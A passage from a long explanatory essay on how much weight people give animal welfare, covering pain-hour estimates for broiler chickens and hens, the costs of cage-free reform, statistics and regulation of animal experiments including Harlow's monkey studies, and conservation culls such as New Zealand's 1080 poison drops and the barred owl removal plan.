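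Welfare Footprint turns findings like these into hours in each of its four categories of pain. Its researchers list the things that go wrong in a bird's life and divide each into stages, such as the onset of an injury and its healing. They use evidence on behaviour, nerves, and responses to painkillers to estimate how long each stage lasts and how likely its pain is to belong in each category. They then multiply the duration by each probability and by the proportion of birds affected. In an invented example, a leg disorder affects a quarter of the flock and lasts 100 waking hours, with a 30 per cent chance that the pain is disabling and a 70 per cent chance that it is hurtful. The disorder adds 7.5 hours of disabling pain and 17.5 hours of hurtful pain to the average bird's life.

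The group's 2022 analysis compared ordinary broilers with birds raised to the Better Chicken Commitment, a set of standards that requires a slower-growing breed, more room and a less painful method of slaughter. It estimated that the change spares each bird at least 33 hours of disabling pain (range 13 to 53), about two-thirds of the total. The estimate for hurtful pain was 79 hours saved, with a range from 260 hours saved to 99 hours added. Hurtful pain could increase because the slower-growing birds live longer and so have more time to feel it.

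The result for disabling pain is firmer, as even its lower bound is well above zero. The absolute numbers are less reliable. If 33 hours is two-thirds of the total, an ordinary broiler has about 50 hours of disabling pain from all causes, which is slightly less than the 54 hours that the group elsewhere attributes to lameness alone. No direct measurement exists to check the key judgement that a limping bird's pain is disabling and not just hurtful. Evidence on painkillers shows that lame birds want relief, but not how badly they want it. Estimates of prevalence also come mostly from particular countries and years, and the birds have changed since.

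Still, the method is more useful than the usual approach of counting animals and describing the worst conditions found anywhere on a farm, because each assumption is a number that a critic can change. For example, someone who thinks the researchers overstate lameness can halve its share of disabling pain and recalculate the total.

### Whether the chickens are better off existing

A defender of farming can accept all of this and still deny that chickens would be better off if people lost interest in them, because there would be almost no chickens without the demand for chicken. The Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen joked that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon.

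Henry Salt, an English campaigner for animals, replied in *Logic of the Larder* (1914) that it makes no sense to talk of doing a pig a favour by breeding it. He thought the argument was confused because it compares existing with not existing. A living person can be glad to be alive, but nobody misses out by never being born. The problem with this reply is that if creating a good life can't benefit the one who lives it, creating a miserable life can't harm the one who lives it either. There would then be nothing wrong with breeding a hen for a battery cage until she was in it.

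Salt's other reply holds up better. Even if being born is a benefit, it doesn't follow that whoever arranged the birth may treat the animal however he likes. If it did, almost any treatment could be justified, and Salt noted that slave-breeders had used the same argument. A parent who gives a child life doesn't earn the right to put the child to work in a mine, even if the child would rather have lived that life than none.

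Whether farm animals' lives are good on balance is a factual question, which the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk took up in *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011). Norwood, who does not want to abolish farming, scored the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10, where anything below zero means the animal would be better off dead. He gave beef cattle 6, dairy cows 4 and meat chickens 3. The chickens' parents got −4, pigs raised for meat −2 and hens in cages −8. On these scores, an argument for farming that depends on the animals having good lives defends beef but not eggs from caged hens.

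The score for meat chickens matters most because there are so many of them, but it is one person's judgement. Welfare Footprint's figures make it look too high. They imply about 330 hours of hurtful pain as well as the 50 hours of disabling pain, which together would fill about half the waking hours of a six-week life. Pains from different causes can overlap, so the true share is probably lower, and the figures don't measure whatever pleasure a chicken gets from eating, resting or bathing in dust. Someone who thinks those pleasures are considerable could still give a score above zero, though it is hard to see how anyone could be confident of it.

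Even a score of 3 wouldn't show that the pain is acceptable, because the farmer could nearly always have given the same bird a somewhat better life for a little more money. A life worth living can also include many bad days, which a bird that was never bred would not have.

### What a small welfare weight has changed

People do pay something to improve farm animals' lives, most visibly for hens. In 1999 the European Union agreed to ban the barren battery cage, which gave each hen 550 square centimetres, and the ban came into force in 2012. Farmers could still use "enriched" cages with 750 square centimetres per hen, a perch and a nest. Many shops have since gone further than the law requires, and about three-fifths of the EU's hens now live outside cages. In the United States, campaigners concentrated on companies. McDonald's promised in 2015 to stop buying eggs from caged hens for its American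 restaurants and finished the change in 2024. Over about the same period, the share of American hens outside cages rose from around a tenth to more than two-fifths.

The extra cost of housing hens outside ordinary cages is small per egg. *Effects of housing system on the costs of commercial egg production* (William Matthews and Daniel Sumner, 2015) compared three kinds of housing on one commercial farm in the Midwest. Eggs from the cage-free aviary cost 36 per cent more to produce than eggs from ordinary cages, and eggs from enriched cages cost 13 per cent more. If a dozen ordinary eggs cost 70 cents to produce, the aviary adds 25 cents, or about 2 cents an egg.

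Welfare Footprint estimates that moving a hen from a cage to an aviary spares her at least 275 hours of disabling pain and 2,313 hours of hurtful pain over her laying life. If she lays 400 eggs, the extra cost is about $8, or 3 cents per hour of disabling pain, even ignoring the hurtful pain. Anyone who would pay 3 cents to spare a hen an hour of disabling pain therefore has a large enough welfare weight to want the aviary, and even a very small weight is enough.

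Hens in an aviary can injure themselves in collisions and peck at far more neighbours than they could in a cage. Farmers who had just switched from cages often lost more birds. Cynthia Schuck-Paim and colleagues (2021) examined records from 16 countries and found that deaths in cage-free flocks fell as farmers gained experience, until the difference from caged flocks had largely disappeared.

Reform has gone much more slowly for meat chickens, which outnumber hens many times over. In a 2024 study commissioned by the European poultry industry, the consultants ADAS estimated that meeting the Better Chicken Commitment would raise the cost of each kilogram of meat by 37.5 per cent. The industry had an interest in a high figure, but slower-growing birds do cost more to raise because they eat more and occupy a shed for longer. Most American companies that signed the commitment set a deadline of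 2024, but few had changed breeds by then. Dutch supermarkets did switch and now sell only slower-growing birds as fresh chicken, though Dutch farmers still raise fast-growing ones for export.

The law in 2026 also offers modest protection, mostly for hens. In the European Union, 1.4 million people signed a petition to end caged farming, and in 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023. It missed that date and later moved its target to the end of 2026, so enriched cages remain legal in most member states. In the United States, no federal law governs how farmers treat animals on the farm, and the federal humane slaughter law doesn't cover poultry. Around ten states have passed their own laws against caged eggs. California's is the best known because it also forbids the sale of eggs and pork from other states that don't meet its standards. The Supreme Court upheld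 it in 2023, but the Justice Department sued California over its egg rules in 2025, and members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills to stop states from imposing such rules on farmers in other states.

Of the 124 billion farmed fish killed in 2019, 70 to 72 per cent lived where no welfare law covered them, and fewer than 1 per cent had any species-specific legal protection at slaughter, according to Compassion in World Farming's *New study shows huge increase in global farmed fish numbers* (2023). Reformers have succeeded most where there are few animals and the cost per animal is low, so a list of successful reforms makes progress look greater than a count of the animals they reach.

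### What people say and what they buy

Bentham's Bulldog writes that nearly everyone opposes the suffering of farm animals and that most people would abolish factory farms if they could, although few change what they eat. He gives no data, but a 2008 vote in California supports his claim: 63 per cent of voters approved a measure requiring farmers to give hens room to turn around and spread their wings. Cage-free and organic eggs then made up less than a tenth of the eggs sold in the state, so a large share of the people who voted for the measure must have been buying eggs from caged hens.

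People who vote to ban eggs from caged hens but don't buy cage-free eggs may be hypocrites, but there are other explanations. A shopper who buys cage-free eggs pays extra to help a few hens, whereas a voter who backs a ban helps make every other buyer pay too. Someone who cares only a little about hens' welfare can sensibly vote for the ban and still buy the cheaper eggs. Shoppers may also not know what the labels mean, or may not be thinking about hens when they buy eggs.

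A randomised experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested what happens when people do think about the ethics of eating meat. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), they assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a video, and spent 50 minutes in discussion. Later the students answered a questionnaire. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, from before and after the class, so they didn't have to rely on what the students said they ate.

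Of the students who had studied meat, 43 per cent agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals was unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others. Before the class, 52 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99 in each group contained meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45 per cent among those who had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent among the others.

About an hour of argument raised the share of students who called factory-farmed meat unethical by 14 percentage points, to 43 per cent, and cut the share of purchases containing meat by 7 points, to nearly half. These figures don't show how many students bought meat they considered unethical, since the objectors and the vegetarians may largely be the same people. The receipts covered only campus restaurants during one term, so they can't show whether the change lasted. A separate attempt to measure food choices with vouchers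 found no clear effect because too few students used them.

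## Animals in experiments

Experimenters mostly use animals as stand-ins for people, so they look for animals that react as people do, and some of the reactions they want to study are forms of suffering. A psychologist who studies fear in monkeys could not do her experiment if they stopped feeling fear, whereas a chicken breeder would lose nothing if his birds stopped feeling pain.

This isn't true of every experiment. A toxicologist testing whether a chemical damages the liver needs an animal whose liver is like a person's, and the animal could be unconscious. But someone who studies depression or chronic pain, like the scientist testing a painkiller, usually has to cause the condition in the animal first.

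### Too unlike people or too like them

The philosophers Peter Singer, in *Animal Liberation* (1975), and James Rachels, in *Created from Animals* (1990), posed a dilemma about animal experiments. If an animal is not much like a person, researchers won't learn much about people by experimenting on it. If it is like a person, then whatever makes it wrong to do the experiment on a person probably makes it wrong to do it on the animal.

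Defenders of animal research reply that partial similarity is enough. A mouse's immune system works much as a person's does, but a mouse can't make plans or give consent. Someone who thinks these abilities protect people from experimenters can treat the mouse as a good model of infection and still deny that it has the same moral claims as a person. Some critics of animal research go further than Singer and Rachels and say that it reveals nothing about people. Tim Morris, a specialist in laboratory animal welfare, called that inconceivable in comments published by the Science Media Centre when the European Commission rejected a petition to ban animal research.

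The reply works well for immune cells but much less well when the experimenter is studying the capacity to suffer. A researcher who uses a monkey's despair as a model of human despair has accepted that the two are alike. An AI that simulated people to see how they react to distress would have accepted the same about simulated and human distress. The researcher can still say that a monkey's despair matters less than a person's, or that the knowledge justifies the suffering.

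Singer accepts the second answer in principle. He asks whether the experimenter would do the same to a human with brain damage whose mental life was similar to the animal's, and thinks that most experimenters would not. But in a 2006 BBC documentary, the neurosurgeon Tipu Aziz told Singer that work on about 100 monkeys had helped about 40,000 patients with Parkinson's disease, and Singer said he would have to agree that such research was justified. The dilemma therefore doesn't rule out all experiments on animals, but it challenges people who rely on animals' similarity to humans when interpreting results and ignore it when deciding how to house the animals.

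### Harlow's monkeys

Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, took rhesus monkeys from their mothers within hours of birth. In *The Nature of Love* (1958), he described giving eight infants two artificial mothers each, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. Four got their milk from the wire mother and four from the cloth one. Both groups spent most of their time clinging to the cloth mother, and they ran to it when Harlow frightened them with a mechanical toy. The result was strong evidence against the view, held by many psychologists at the time, that infants love their mothers because their mothers feed them.

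Harlow then studied infant monkeys kept without any company. In *Total Social Isolation in Monkeys* (1965), he and two colleagues reported keeping infants alone in steel chambers for three, six or twelve months. The monkeys came out in a state of shock, clutching themselves and rocking. One of the six isolated for three months refused to eat and died, but the other five recovered well. Six months of isolation did lasting damage to a monkey's ability to play and to defend itself. After twelve months, the monkeys were so helpless against attacks from normal monkeys that the researchers had to stop putting them together.

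Around 1970, Harlow and his student Stephen Suomi built a narrow chamber with sloping steel sides specifically to make young monkeys depressed. Harlow called it the pit of despair.

The scientific value of the cloth-mother experiments is easier to defend than that of the isolation chambers. Doctors had already seen that children in bleak orphanages developed badly, but those children also caught more infections and often had little to look at or play with, whereas Harlow could vary one thing at a time. The chambers mostly added detail to the finding that isolation is very bad for an infant monkey, although Suomi and Harlow found that the company of younger, normal monkeys could undo much of the damage from six months alone.

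John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who developed attachment theory, used the cloth-mother results to argue that children need affection as well as food. The experiments also turned people against animal research. Singer and Rachels discussed them at length, and Gene Sackett, one of Harlow's students, told the journalist Deborah Blum that he thought they had helped to create the American animal liberation movement. Harlow was extremely interested in monkeys but gave their welfare almost no weight. He told a newspaper in 1974 that he had never had any love for them and cared only whether they gave him results he could publish.

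European Union law now lists the prolonged isolation of social animals such as monkeys and dogs as an example of severe suffering.

### How many animals, and how badly they suffer

Nobody knows how many animals the world's laboratories use, because most countries publish no figures. The Guardian (2008) reported an estimate of 115 million for 2005. It described the United States as the largest user and said that official US figures left out mice, rats, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians.

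A later estimate by the same method put the number at 192.1 million for 2015. The researchers started with official figures from 37 countries, then predicted the numbers for another 142 from how many scientific papers each country published. This gave 79.9 million animals in procedures. The rest are mainly animals that laboratories killed for their tissues, bred as surplus, or kept to maintain genetically modified strains. Cruelty Free International, which campaigns against animal testing, ranks China first with about 20 million experiments. The group's director of science, Katy Taylor, worked on the 2015 estimate.

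More than half of the total is therefore extrapolated from a figure that is itself partly a prediction. According to Faunalytics' *How Many Animals Are Used For Science In Mexico?*, a later study put Mexico's use in 2015 at 484,235 animals, while the model had predicted 277,689. Published papers are a poor guide to the number of animals that die in teaching or unpublished research, so the model's predictions may be too low for other countries too, though we can't tell by how much from a single country.

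Europe has much better figures, and they include how badly the animals suffered. The European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026) covers the EU and Norway in 2023, when researchers used 7.97 million animals 8.08 million times. The Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) counts 2.54 million procedures. Of these, 1.32 million were experiments, and the rest were for creating and breeding genetically altered animals. Researchers in both places classify each use by how severely the animal actually suffered.

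| Severity class | Meaning | EU and Norway, all uses, 2023 (%) | Great Britain, experiments, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-threshold | Less than the pain of a skilled injection | Included in mild | 17.2 |
| Non-recovery | The animal is under general anaesthetic throughout and never wakes | 3.1 | 4 |
| Mild | Slight pain or distress that soon passes | 51.9 | 49 |
| Moderate | Obvious disturbance that doesn't threaten life, as after most surgery with good pain relief | 36.3 | 28.9 |
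| Severe | Major departure from normal health, such as an illness that leaves the animal needing help to eat | 8.7 | 1.3 |

In the EU, the 8.7 per cent of uses that were severe amounted to 703,461 in one year. The largest numbers were in research on animal diseases and on the nervous system, and in potency testing, in which manufacturers check the strength of each batch of a product such as a vaccine. Another 9,294 were uses of rodents in tests to find the dose or concentration that kills half the animals.

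Some of the severe suffering occurs in work that does not depend on animals' similarity to people. To make antibodies by the mouse ascites method, technicians inject mice with tumour cells that make the abdomen fill with fluid, then draw off the fluid. The procedure was severe for 95 per cent of the animals, or about 34,000 rodents. Laboratories can make antibodies without animals, and British laboratories reported no use of the ascites method in 2025. France accounted for 98.5 per cent of the European total.

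British researchers reported roughly 17,000 severe experiments in 2025, down from roughly 49,000 in 2024, when the share was 3.4 per cent. The Home Office doesn't explain the fall, and a change this large in one year may partly reflect how people fill in the forms. Licence holders report the severity of their own experiments, and an animal found dead counts as severe unless someone can make an informed judgement that it didn't suffer severely first. The Home Office's inspectors concluded that an earlier shift from mild to sub-threshold in the breeding figures came from people learning to use the categories. Comparisons between countries are also unreliable, since the Commission warns that countries use animals for different purposes. In Germany, 3.6 per cent of uses were severe, according to *Less than two million laboratory animals for the first time*, a release from the country's Federal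 Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR).

Published figures also depend on which procedures they count. *Animal research statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (Hobson, 2026), written for a group that supports animal research, reports that 81 per cent of British procedures were mild or sub-threshold. The figure for experiments alone is about 66 per cent. *EU Statistics Reveal Millions of Animals Still Suffering in Laboratories* (2026), by the campaign group PETA, gives 9,073,608 procedures for the EU and Norway, because it adds the creation and upkeep of genetically altered strains to the Commission's 8.08 million.

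Both totals leave out the animals that laboratories breed and then kill without using them in a procedure. The European Commission's *Union overview on the implementation of Directive 2010/63/EU* (2024) puts their number at about 9.5 million in 2022, more than the 8.4 million used for the first time that year. Some were too old to breed or had the wrong genes, and researchers took organs or tissue from 1.6 million of the 9.5 million. Most of these animals presumably suffered much less than those in severe experiments, but the official system has no severity class for living in a small cage. The British assessments leave out harm from housing and transport. Both countries' figures give the number of animals and a rough severity but not how long the suffering lasted, so nobody can use them to estimate total hours of pain, as Welfare Footprint does for chickens.

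### A limited weight in law

*The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (1959), by the British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch, set out the rules that most laboratories now profess to follow. Under these rules, researchers should replace animals with other methods where they can, reduce the number of animals they use, and refine their procedures to cause less pain. According to EARA, an association that advocates for animal research in Europe, EU law adopts these three Rs, with reduction meaning the use of the fewest animals that still give scientifically valid results.

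That condition limits what the three Rs can do. A researcher who follows them must avoid any suffering that the experiment doesn't need, but she can still run the experiment. Harlow, for example, could have used fewer monkeys and warmer chambers and still isolated infants for a year. Even a very small concern for animals' welfare would justify such changes if they were easy to make.

The law applies a second test, the harm–benefit review. Before a project starts, the authorities must judge whether its expected benefits outweigh the harm to the animals, and they can refuse it even if the science is good. British inspectors do the same, according to the Animals in Science Regulation Unit's *Annual report 2025*. Reviewers are applying a welfare weight, weighing the animals' welfare against knowledge as a farmer weighs it against money, but the law doesn't specify how large that weight should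 be.

EU law forbids experiments that cause severe suffering that is likely to last and that nobody can relieve, unless a government invokes an emergency clause. The European Commission reports that no government did so in the law's first ten years. In Britain, a researcher who wants to use a cat, dog, horse or monkey must also show that no other species would do. Pigs don't get that protection, though few people would claim that a pig suffers less than a horse. The extra protection for cats, dogs and horses seems to reflect people's affection for them at least as much as the animals' capacity to suffer.

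German authorities rarely reject applications for animal experiments. For *Over 99 percent of all animal experiment applications in Germany are approved*, Doctors Against Animal Experiments collected figures from every German state and found that authorities rejected 56 of 6,723 applications between 2022 and 2024, or 0.83 per cent. Applicants withdrew another 4 to 5 per cent. The group opposes animal experiments, but its figures came from the authorities.

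A refusal rate this low could mean that reviewers give the animals almost no weight, or that researchers have learned not to submit projects a strict reviewer would reject. Germany revised its law in 2021 to strengthen the review, but refusals barely moved from the 0.75 per cent of 2015 to 2017. This gives some reason to favour the first explanation, because if reviewers had suddenly become much stricter, they should have refused more applications at first. Strittmatter (2019) blames the law, which accepts a wide range of purposes and leaves the authorities to check only whether an application is plausible. The group also found that many states keep no useful record of the changes they require before approval, so nobody can tell how much suffering those changes prevent.

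The speed of approval may matter as well. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) normally gives the authorities 40 working days to decide whether to approve a project. After approval, enforcement depends on inspections, and eight of the countries in the Commission's overview made no unannounced inspections in 2022. In Britain, reported breaches of the law in 2024 involved over 22,000 animals, according to Cruelty Free International's *Over 22,000 animals suffer in UK laboratory law breaches*, which cites the regulator. In five cases, laboratories kept animals alive after they should have killed them to end their suffering.

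### Replacing the animals

US agencies have recently begun to push for alternatives to animal testing. Congress removed the legal requirement for animal tests in 2022. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration announced that it would phase out animal testing for monoclonal antibodies, a large class of drugs, and aimed to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years. In December it proposed dropping long toxicity tests on monkeys for many of these drugs. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's medical research, set up an office in 2025 to promote methods that don't use animals.

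The agency's main argument was the first half of the dilemma, that the animals are too unlike people. An antibody designed for a human protein may do nothing in an animal, or may provoke an immune reaction that a patient wouldn't have. The agency also noted that more than 90 per cent of drugs that look safe and effective in animals are never approved. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it leaves out the dangerous drugs that were never given to people because of animal tests.

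The British government published its strategy, *Replacing animals in science*, in November 2025. The government aimed to use only validated alternatives by the end of 2025 for tests of whether an injectable product causes fever, and by the end of 2026 for tests of skin irritation, eye irritation and skin allergy. These first targets are easy, since the Home Office counted no fever tests of this kind in 2025, no skin or eye irritation tests for British regulators, and 31 skin allergy tests on mice. The government also aims to end licences for the forced swim test as a model of depression, in which researchers put a mouse in water it cannot get out of. British laboratories reported 93 such procedures in 2025, but 53 of those were actually memory tests.

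The strategy seeks to cut the use of dogs and monkeys by at least 35 per cent by 2030 in studies of how the body absorbs and clears a drug. But in 2025, experiments on dogs rose by 9 per cent and those on monkeys by 15 per cent.

Animal use was already falling before these policies. The British total for 2025 is the lowest under the 1986 law governing these experiments, but it has fallen every year since 2021, and a strategy published in November 2025 can't have affected it much. In the EU, total uses fell by 10 per cent between 2018 and 2023, and severe uses fell by 28 per cent. Tests that regulators require fell by 35 per cent, with large drops in several areas where alternatives had become available. But tests under the laws on industrial chemicals rose by 41 per cent, perhaps because regulators had been telling companies to fill gaps in old safety files. In the United States, it will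 be hard to tell whether the new policy works as long as official figures omit mice and rats.

Experiments already involve far fewer animals than farming. Based on the estimate of 192.1 million animals used in science, people slaughter about 460 land animals for food for every animal used in science, not counting fish. The average laboratory animal would have to suffer about 460 times as much as the average farm animal for total suffering to be equal, and about half of European uses are mild. But in the worst experiments, individual animals may well suffer more intensely than most chickens ever do, as when a mouse's abdomen fills with tumour fluid. An infant monkey in Harlow's chamber suffered because a scientist had good reason to think that its mind worked like a child's.

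## Hunting, pest control and conservation

A farmer would give up hens if something cheaper laid eggs, and most experimenters would give up mice for a dish of cells that gave the same data. Conservationists want the animals themselves, so they can't accept a substitute. But they usually want them as a population or a species, and they judge success by counting. New Zealand's Department of Conservation (2025) aims to raise the number of southern dotterels, shorebirds called pukunui in Māori, from 105 to at least 300 by 2035. If a cat kills one dotterel and another fledges, the department's count stays the same. Hunters and fishing fleets also rely on population counts, but they do so to keep killing some of the animals.

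### Choosing a number

Managers of hunting and fishing try to take only as many animals each year as the population replaces, an amount they call the sustainable yield. The simplest model has two constants: K, the number of animals the habitat can support, and r, the rate at which a very small population grows. With N animals alive,

yearly growth = r × N × (1 − N/K)

A small population has few young. As a population nears its carrying capacity, K, food runs short and deaths catch up with births, so growth falls to zero. Growth is highest at half of K, where it equals r × K/4, the maximum sustainable yield. Here r is the growth rate per animal when the population is small. The table shows an invented deer herd with K = 1,000 and r = 0.4.

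| Deer in the herd | Deer added per year | Share of the herd that hunters can shoot each year (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 800 | 64 | 8 |
| 500 | 100 | 20 |
| 200 | 64 | 32 |
| 50 | 19 | 38 |

A fixed quota of 100 deer is dangerous, even though a herd of 500 can just sustain it. If a hard winter kills 50 deer, the remaining 450 add only 99. The herd then shrinks, adds fewer deer each year, and eventually disappears unless someone lowers the quota. Cautious managers therefore aim for a population somewhat above half of K. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) requires coastal states to keep the species they fish at levels that can produce the maximum sustainable yield, with allowance for economic and environmental factors.

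American state agencies control the size of deer herds mainly by deciding how many females hunters may shoot. The target size is a compromise between hunters who want more deer and farmers and drivers who want fewer, so it need not be the size that gives the most meat.

The model doesn't measure how a deer lives or dies. Deer in a smaller herd may be better fed, and a good shot kills faster than starvation, so hunting could improve some deer's lives. But the model would give the same quota if deer felt nothing. Fishing quotas are usually set in tonnes rather than numbers of fish. Alison Mood and Phil Brooke (2024) estimated that fishing fleets caught an average of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year from 2000 to 2019. Many of them die slowly in air. For farmed rainbow trout killed that way, Schuck-Paim and colleagues (2025) estimated about ten minutes of moderate to intense pain per fish,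 with a range of 2 to 22 minutes.

### Poison for the sake of birds

New Zealand's native birds evolved alongside predators that hunted by sight, so many of them protect themselves by keeping still, and some can't fly. Neither trait helps against stoats or rats, which hunt by scent. The Department of Conservation's *Innovate for a predator-free New Zealand* (2026) sets out the government's plan to eradicate rats, possums, stoats, ferrets, weasels and feral cats from the country by 2050. It reports that over 75 per cent of native reptile, bird, bat and freshwater fish species are threatened or at risk, and the most threatened could disappear within two human generations.

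The plan includes five goals for 2030, among them growing populations of threatened species and one city free of predators. None concerns how the predators die, although the plan does call for humane tools. The plan now also targets feral cats. Kinship's *New Zealand Feral Cat Cull 2050* gives an estimate of more than 2.5 million feral cats, which animal welfare groups dispute. About 40 per cent of households have pet cats, which the department promises never to target. It classes cats as companion, stray or feral by where they live and how they relate to people, neither of which affects how much poison hurts them.

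Until eradication is possible, the Department of Conservation suppresses predators on about 1.8 million hectares in rotation. It planned to cover more than 660,000 of them in 2025, according to its *Predator control operations 2025*. Much of the work depends on 1080, or sodium fluoroacetate, a poison that stops cells from turning food into energy. Aircraft can scatter it in bait.

The Department of Conservation's *Predator control gives lifeline to dotterel* (2025) reports that the number of southern dotterels on Stewart Island, the only place they breed, fell from 176 in 2020 to 105 in 2025. Feral cats did most of the killing, and the department expected the birds to die out within three to five years. Traps had failed because rats took the bait before the cats found it. In August 2025, the department and its partner Zero Invasive Predators dropped cereal pellets containing the poison 1080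 over 40,000 hectares. Cats don't eat the pellets, but they are poisoned when they eat rats that have.

The following April, 91 of the 97 adult dotterels that rangers already knew were still alive, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Pukunui population climbs sharply after controversial 1080 drop on Stewart Island* (2026). The rangers also found 56 newly banded young birds, one new adult and five birds without bands, bringing the count to 153, or about 160 with the usual 5 per cent added for missed birds. In earlier years, cats had killed 40 to 50 adults each season, so a loss of six is good evidence that the poison worked. It is less clear how long the effect will last, since the drop covered only half the known breeding areas and cameras have recorded cats at the edges.

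The department could say which dotterels had survived, but it described the cats only as reduced to "very low levels" (Department of Conservation, 2026). The poison also reached the island's white-tailed deer, which were not a target. Cameras detected 75 per cent fewer deer where the bait contained a deer repellent and 97 per cent fewer where it didn't, and hunters found four carcasses. The president of the local whitetail trust, one of the deer's defenders, also spoke of them as a population, asking for one that was viable.

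If the area held just one rat per hectare and the poison killed nearly all of them, about 40,000 rats would have died, or more than 700 for each dotterel added to the count. The poison drop also spared other birds and their eggs, and most of the rats would have died within a year or so anyway, perhaps no more gently. A full comparison would have to include all of this along with the harm to the rats.

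*Behaviour and time to unconsciousness of brushtail possums* (Littin, Gregory and colleagues, 2009) describes how eight possums died after eating a lethal dose of 1080. They took 11 hours and 26 minutes to die on average. Seven retched, beginning about three hours after the dose, and by four hours the possums were losing their coordination. They then spent most of their remaining time lying down with spasms and tremors, and five had seizures. In all, the possums behaved abnormally for about nine and a half hours.

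It is uncertain how much of this a possum feels. Littin and colleagues handled nine more to see when they stopped responding, and only two stopped before they died, although the researchers think the animals' awareness probably faded some time before death. Another eight possums got a dose meant to be survivable. All fell ill and one died.

A panel of New Zealand scientists scored 1080 and other poisons from 1 to 8 for the combined severity and duration of the harm they cause. In MAF Biosecurity New Zealand's *How humane are our pest control tools?* (2010), cyanide scored 4 for possums, 1080 scored 6, and brodifacoum, which makes animals bleed internally, scored 8. The panel had little confidence in its scores for rats, stoats and cats because there were few studies. It also assumed that each poison was used correctly, and it did not consider animals that ate too little to die. Cyanide looks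 like the kindest choice for possums, but workers have to lay it on the ground, which is slow and costly in steep forest.

A manager who gives some weight to the possums' interests might pay for that labour, or for research into more humane ways of killing. SPCA New Zealand, an animal welfare charity, supports protecting native wildlife and wants the government to fund this research.

Eradication could reduce the total number of animals killed. In the table above, managers who treated the animals as pests and held them at 50 would have to kill 19 a year indefinitely. Killing the last 50 as well would mean fewer deaths in total within three years, provided that none came back. The department makes a similar financial argument, saying that repeatedly suppressing predators is expensive.

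### Shooting owls to save owls

A plan to protect the northern spotted owl, which lives in old forests near the Pacific coast of North America, involves the same kind of trade between two very similar animals. Barred owls spread there from the east during the twentieth century. They are larger, eat a wider range of prey, and drive spotted owls out of the forest that remains after logging. In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved the plan, which allows shooters to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years.

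The service had good experimental evidence. David Wiens and colleagues (2021), in *Invader removal triggers competitive release in a threatened avian predator*, removed 2,485 barred owls from parts of five study areas and left other parts alone. Spotted owls then declined by 0.2 per cent a year where barred owls were removed and by 12.1 per cent a year where they weren't. The killing roughly stopped the decline but didn't bring the spotted owls back, so it would have to continue. A little over 100,000 barred owls live in the spotted owl's range, and the plan allows for killing several times that number as more hatch and fly in.

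The service is acting mainly because the Endangered Species Act obliges it to keep the spotted owl from dying out. It also argues that people probably helped the barred owl spread west. Shooters lure an owl close with recorded calls and then fire a shotgun, which should kill most of the birds immediately. An owl that gets away wounded, or a chick whose parents are shot, would suffer much more. Before its experiment, the service commissioned an ethical review from William Lynn, who accepted a limited trial, so it gave the barred owls' lives some weight. Animal welfare groups have sued to stop the plan, and in October 2025 the Senate rejected a resolution that would have cancelled it.

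### Breeding for the count

Captive breeding seems to preserve a species without killing anything, but it may not help the wild population. In the best-known programme, zoos abroad pay China up to $1.1 million a year for a pair of giant pandas, and the money is meant to protect pandas' habitat. *The panda factories*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, drew on more than 10,000 pages of documents and found that China had taken more pandas from the wild than it had freed. According to The Independent, no cub born in an American or European zoo has ever been released into the wild. Zoos could earn cash bonuses for cubs that survived to six months, which gave them a reason to breed pandas whether or not the wild population benefited.

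Pandas breed poorly in captivity, so vets often use artificial insemination. They anaesthetise the animals and collect semen with an electric probe. Axios' *Panda conservation comes at a cost, Times investigation reveals* (2024) reports that aggressive artificial breeding injured pandas and killed at least one, but these cases don't show how common such harm was.

China Daily (2024), a state newspaper, replied that the Times had used outdated, biased and false information and ignored the accepted role of captive breeding in protecting endangered species. Official surveys do support China's claim to have helped wild pandas. They estimated about 1,114 in the 1980s and 1,864 in the survey published in 2015, though the later surveyors searched more thoroughly. Protecting forests probably helped more than breeding cubs did. Even if the species is doing well, that does not undo the injuries to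 individual pandas.

Concern for a species can benefit its members, as it has for the kākāpō, a flightless New Zealand parrot. Only 51 were known in 1995. The Department of Conservation's *Kākāpō population reaches new milestone* (2026) puts the total at 325, including 90 chicks that were added to the official count when they reached 150 days old. Rangers know the birds by name and treat the sick ones, because so few are left that each loss matters to the population. A farmer treats a valuable cow for a similar reason. The rangers' reason will disappear if kākāpō ever become as common as barred owls.

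Even rare animals may suffer serious harm for the sake of a population. *Re-Thinking Felid–Human Entanglements* describes how managers trapped 218 Canada lynx in Alaska and Canada, moved them to Colorado, held them in captivity and released them to restore the species there.

Several of the first lynx starved, and managers then fed later groups for longer before releasing them. *Re-Thinking Felid–Human Entanglements through the Lenses of Compassionate Conservation and Multispecies Studies* treats the project as a case of putting the species before individual animals.

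### Wholes and individuals

Aldo Leopold, an American forester who helped to found wildlife management, gave conservation its best-known moral principle in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949). He wrote that an action is right when it tends to "preserve the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", by which he meant the soil, water, plants and animals of a place. The philosopher J. Baird Callicott developed this principle into a theory in *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (1980). He argued that an animal's worth depends on what it contributes to the community, and that pain is a useful signal, so trying to remove it from nature makes no sense. On this view, shooting deer that are stripping a hillside of plants can be a duty, and a rare plant may matter more than a common mammal.

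Tom Regan called this kind of view environmental fascism in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He thought that each animal with a life of its own has rights that the good of a group can't override, and that members of rare species have no more rights than members of common ones.

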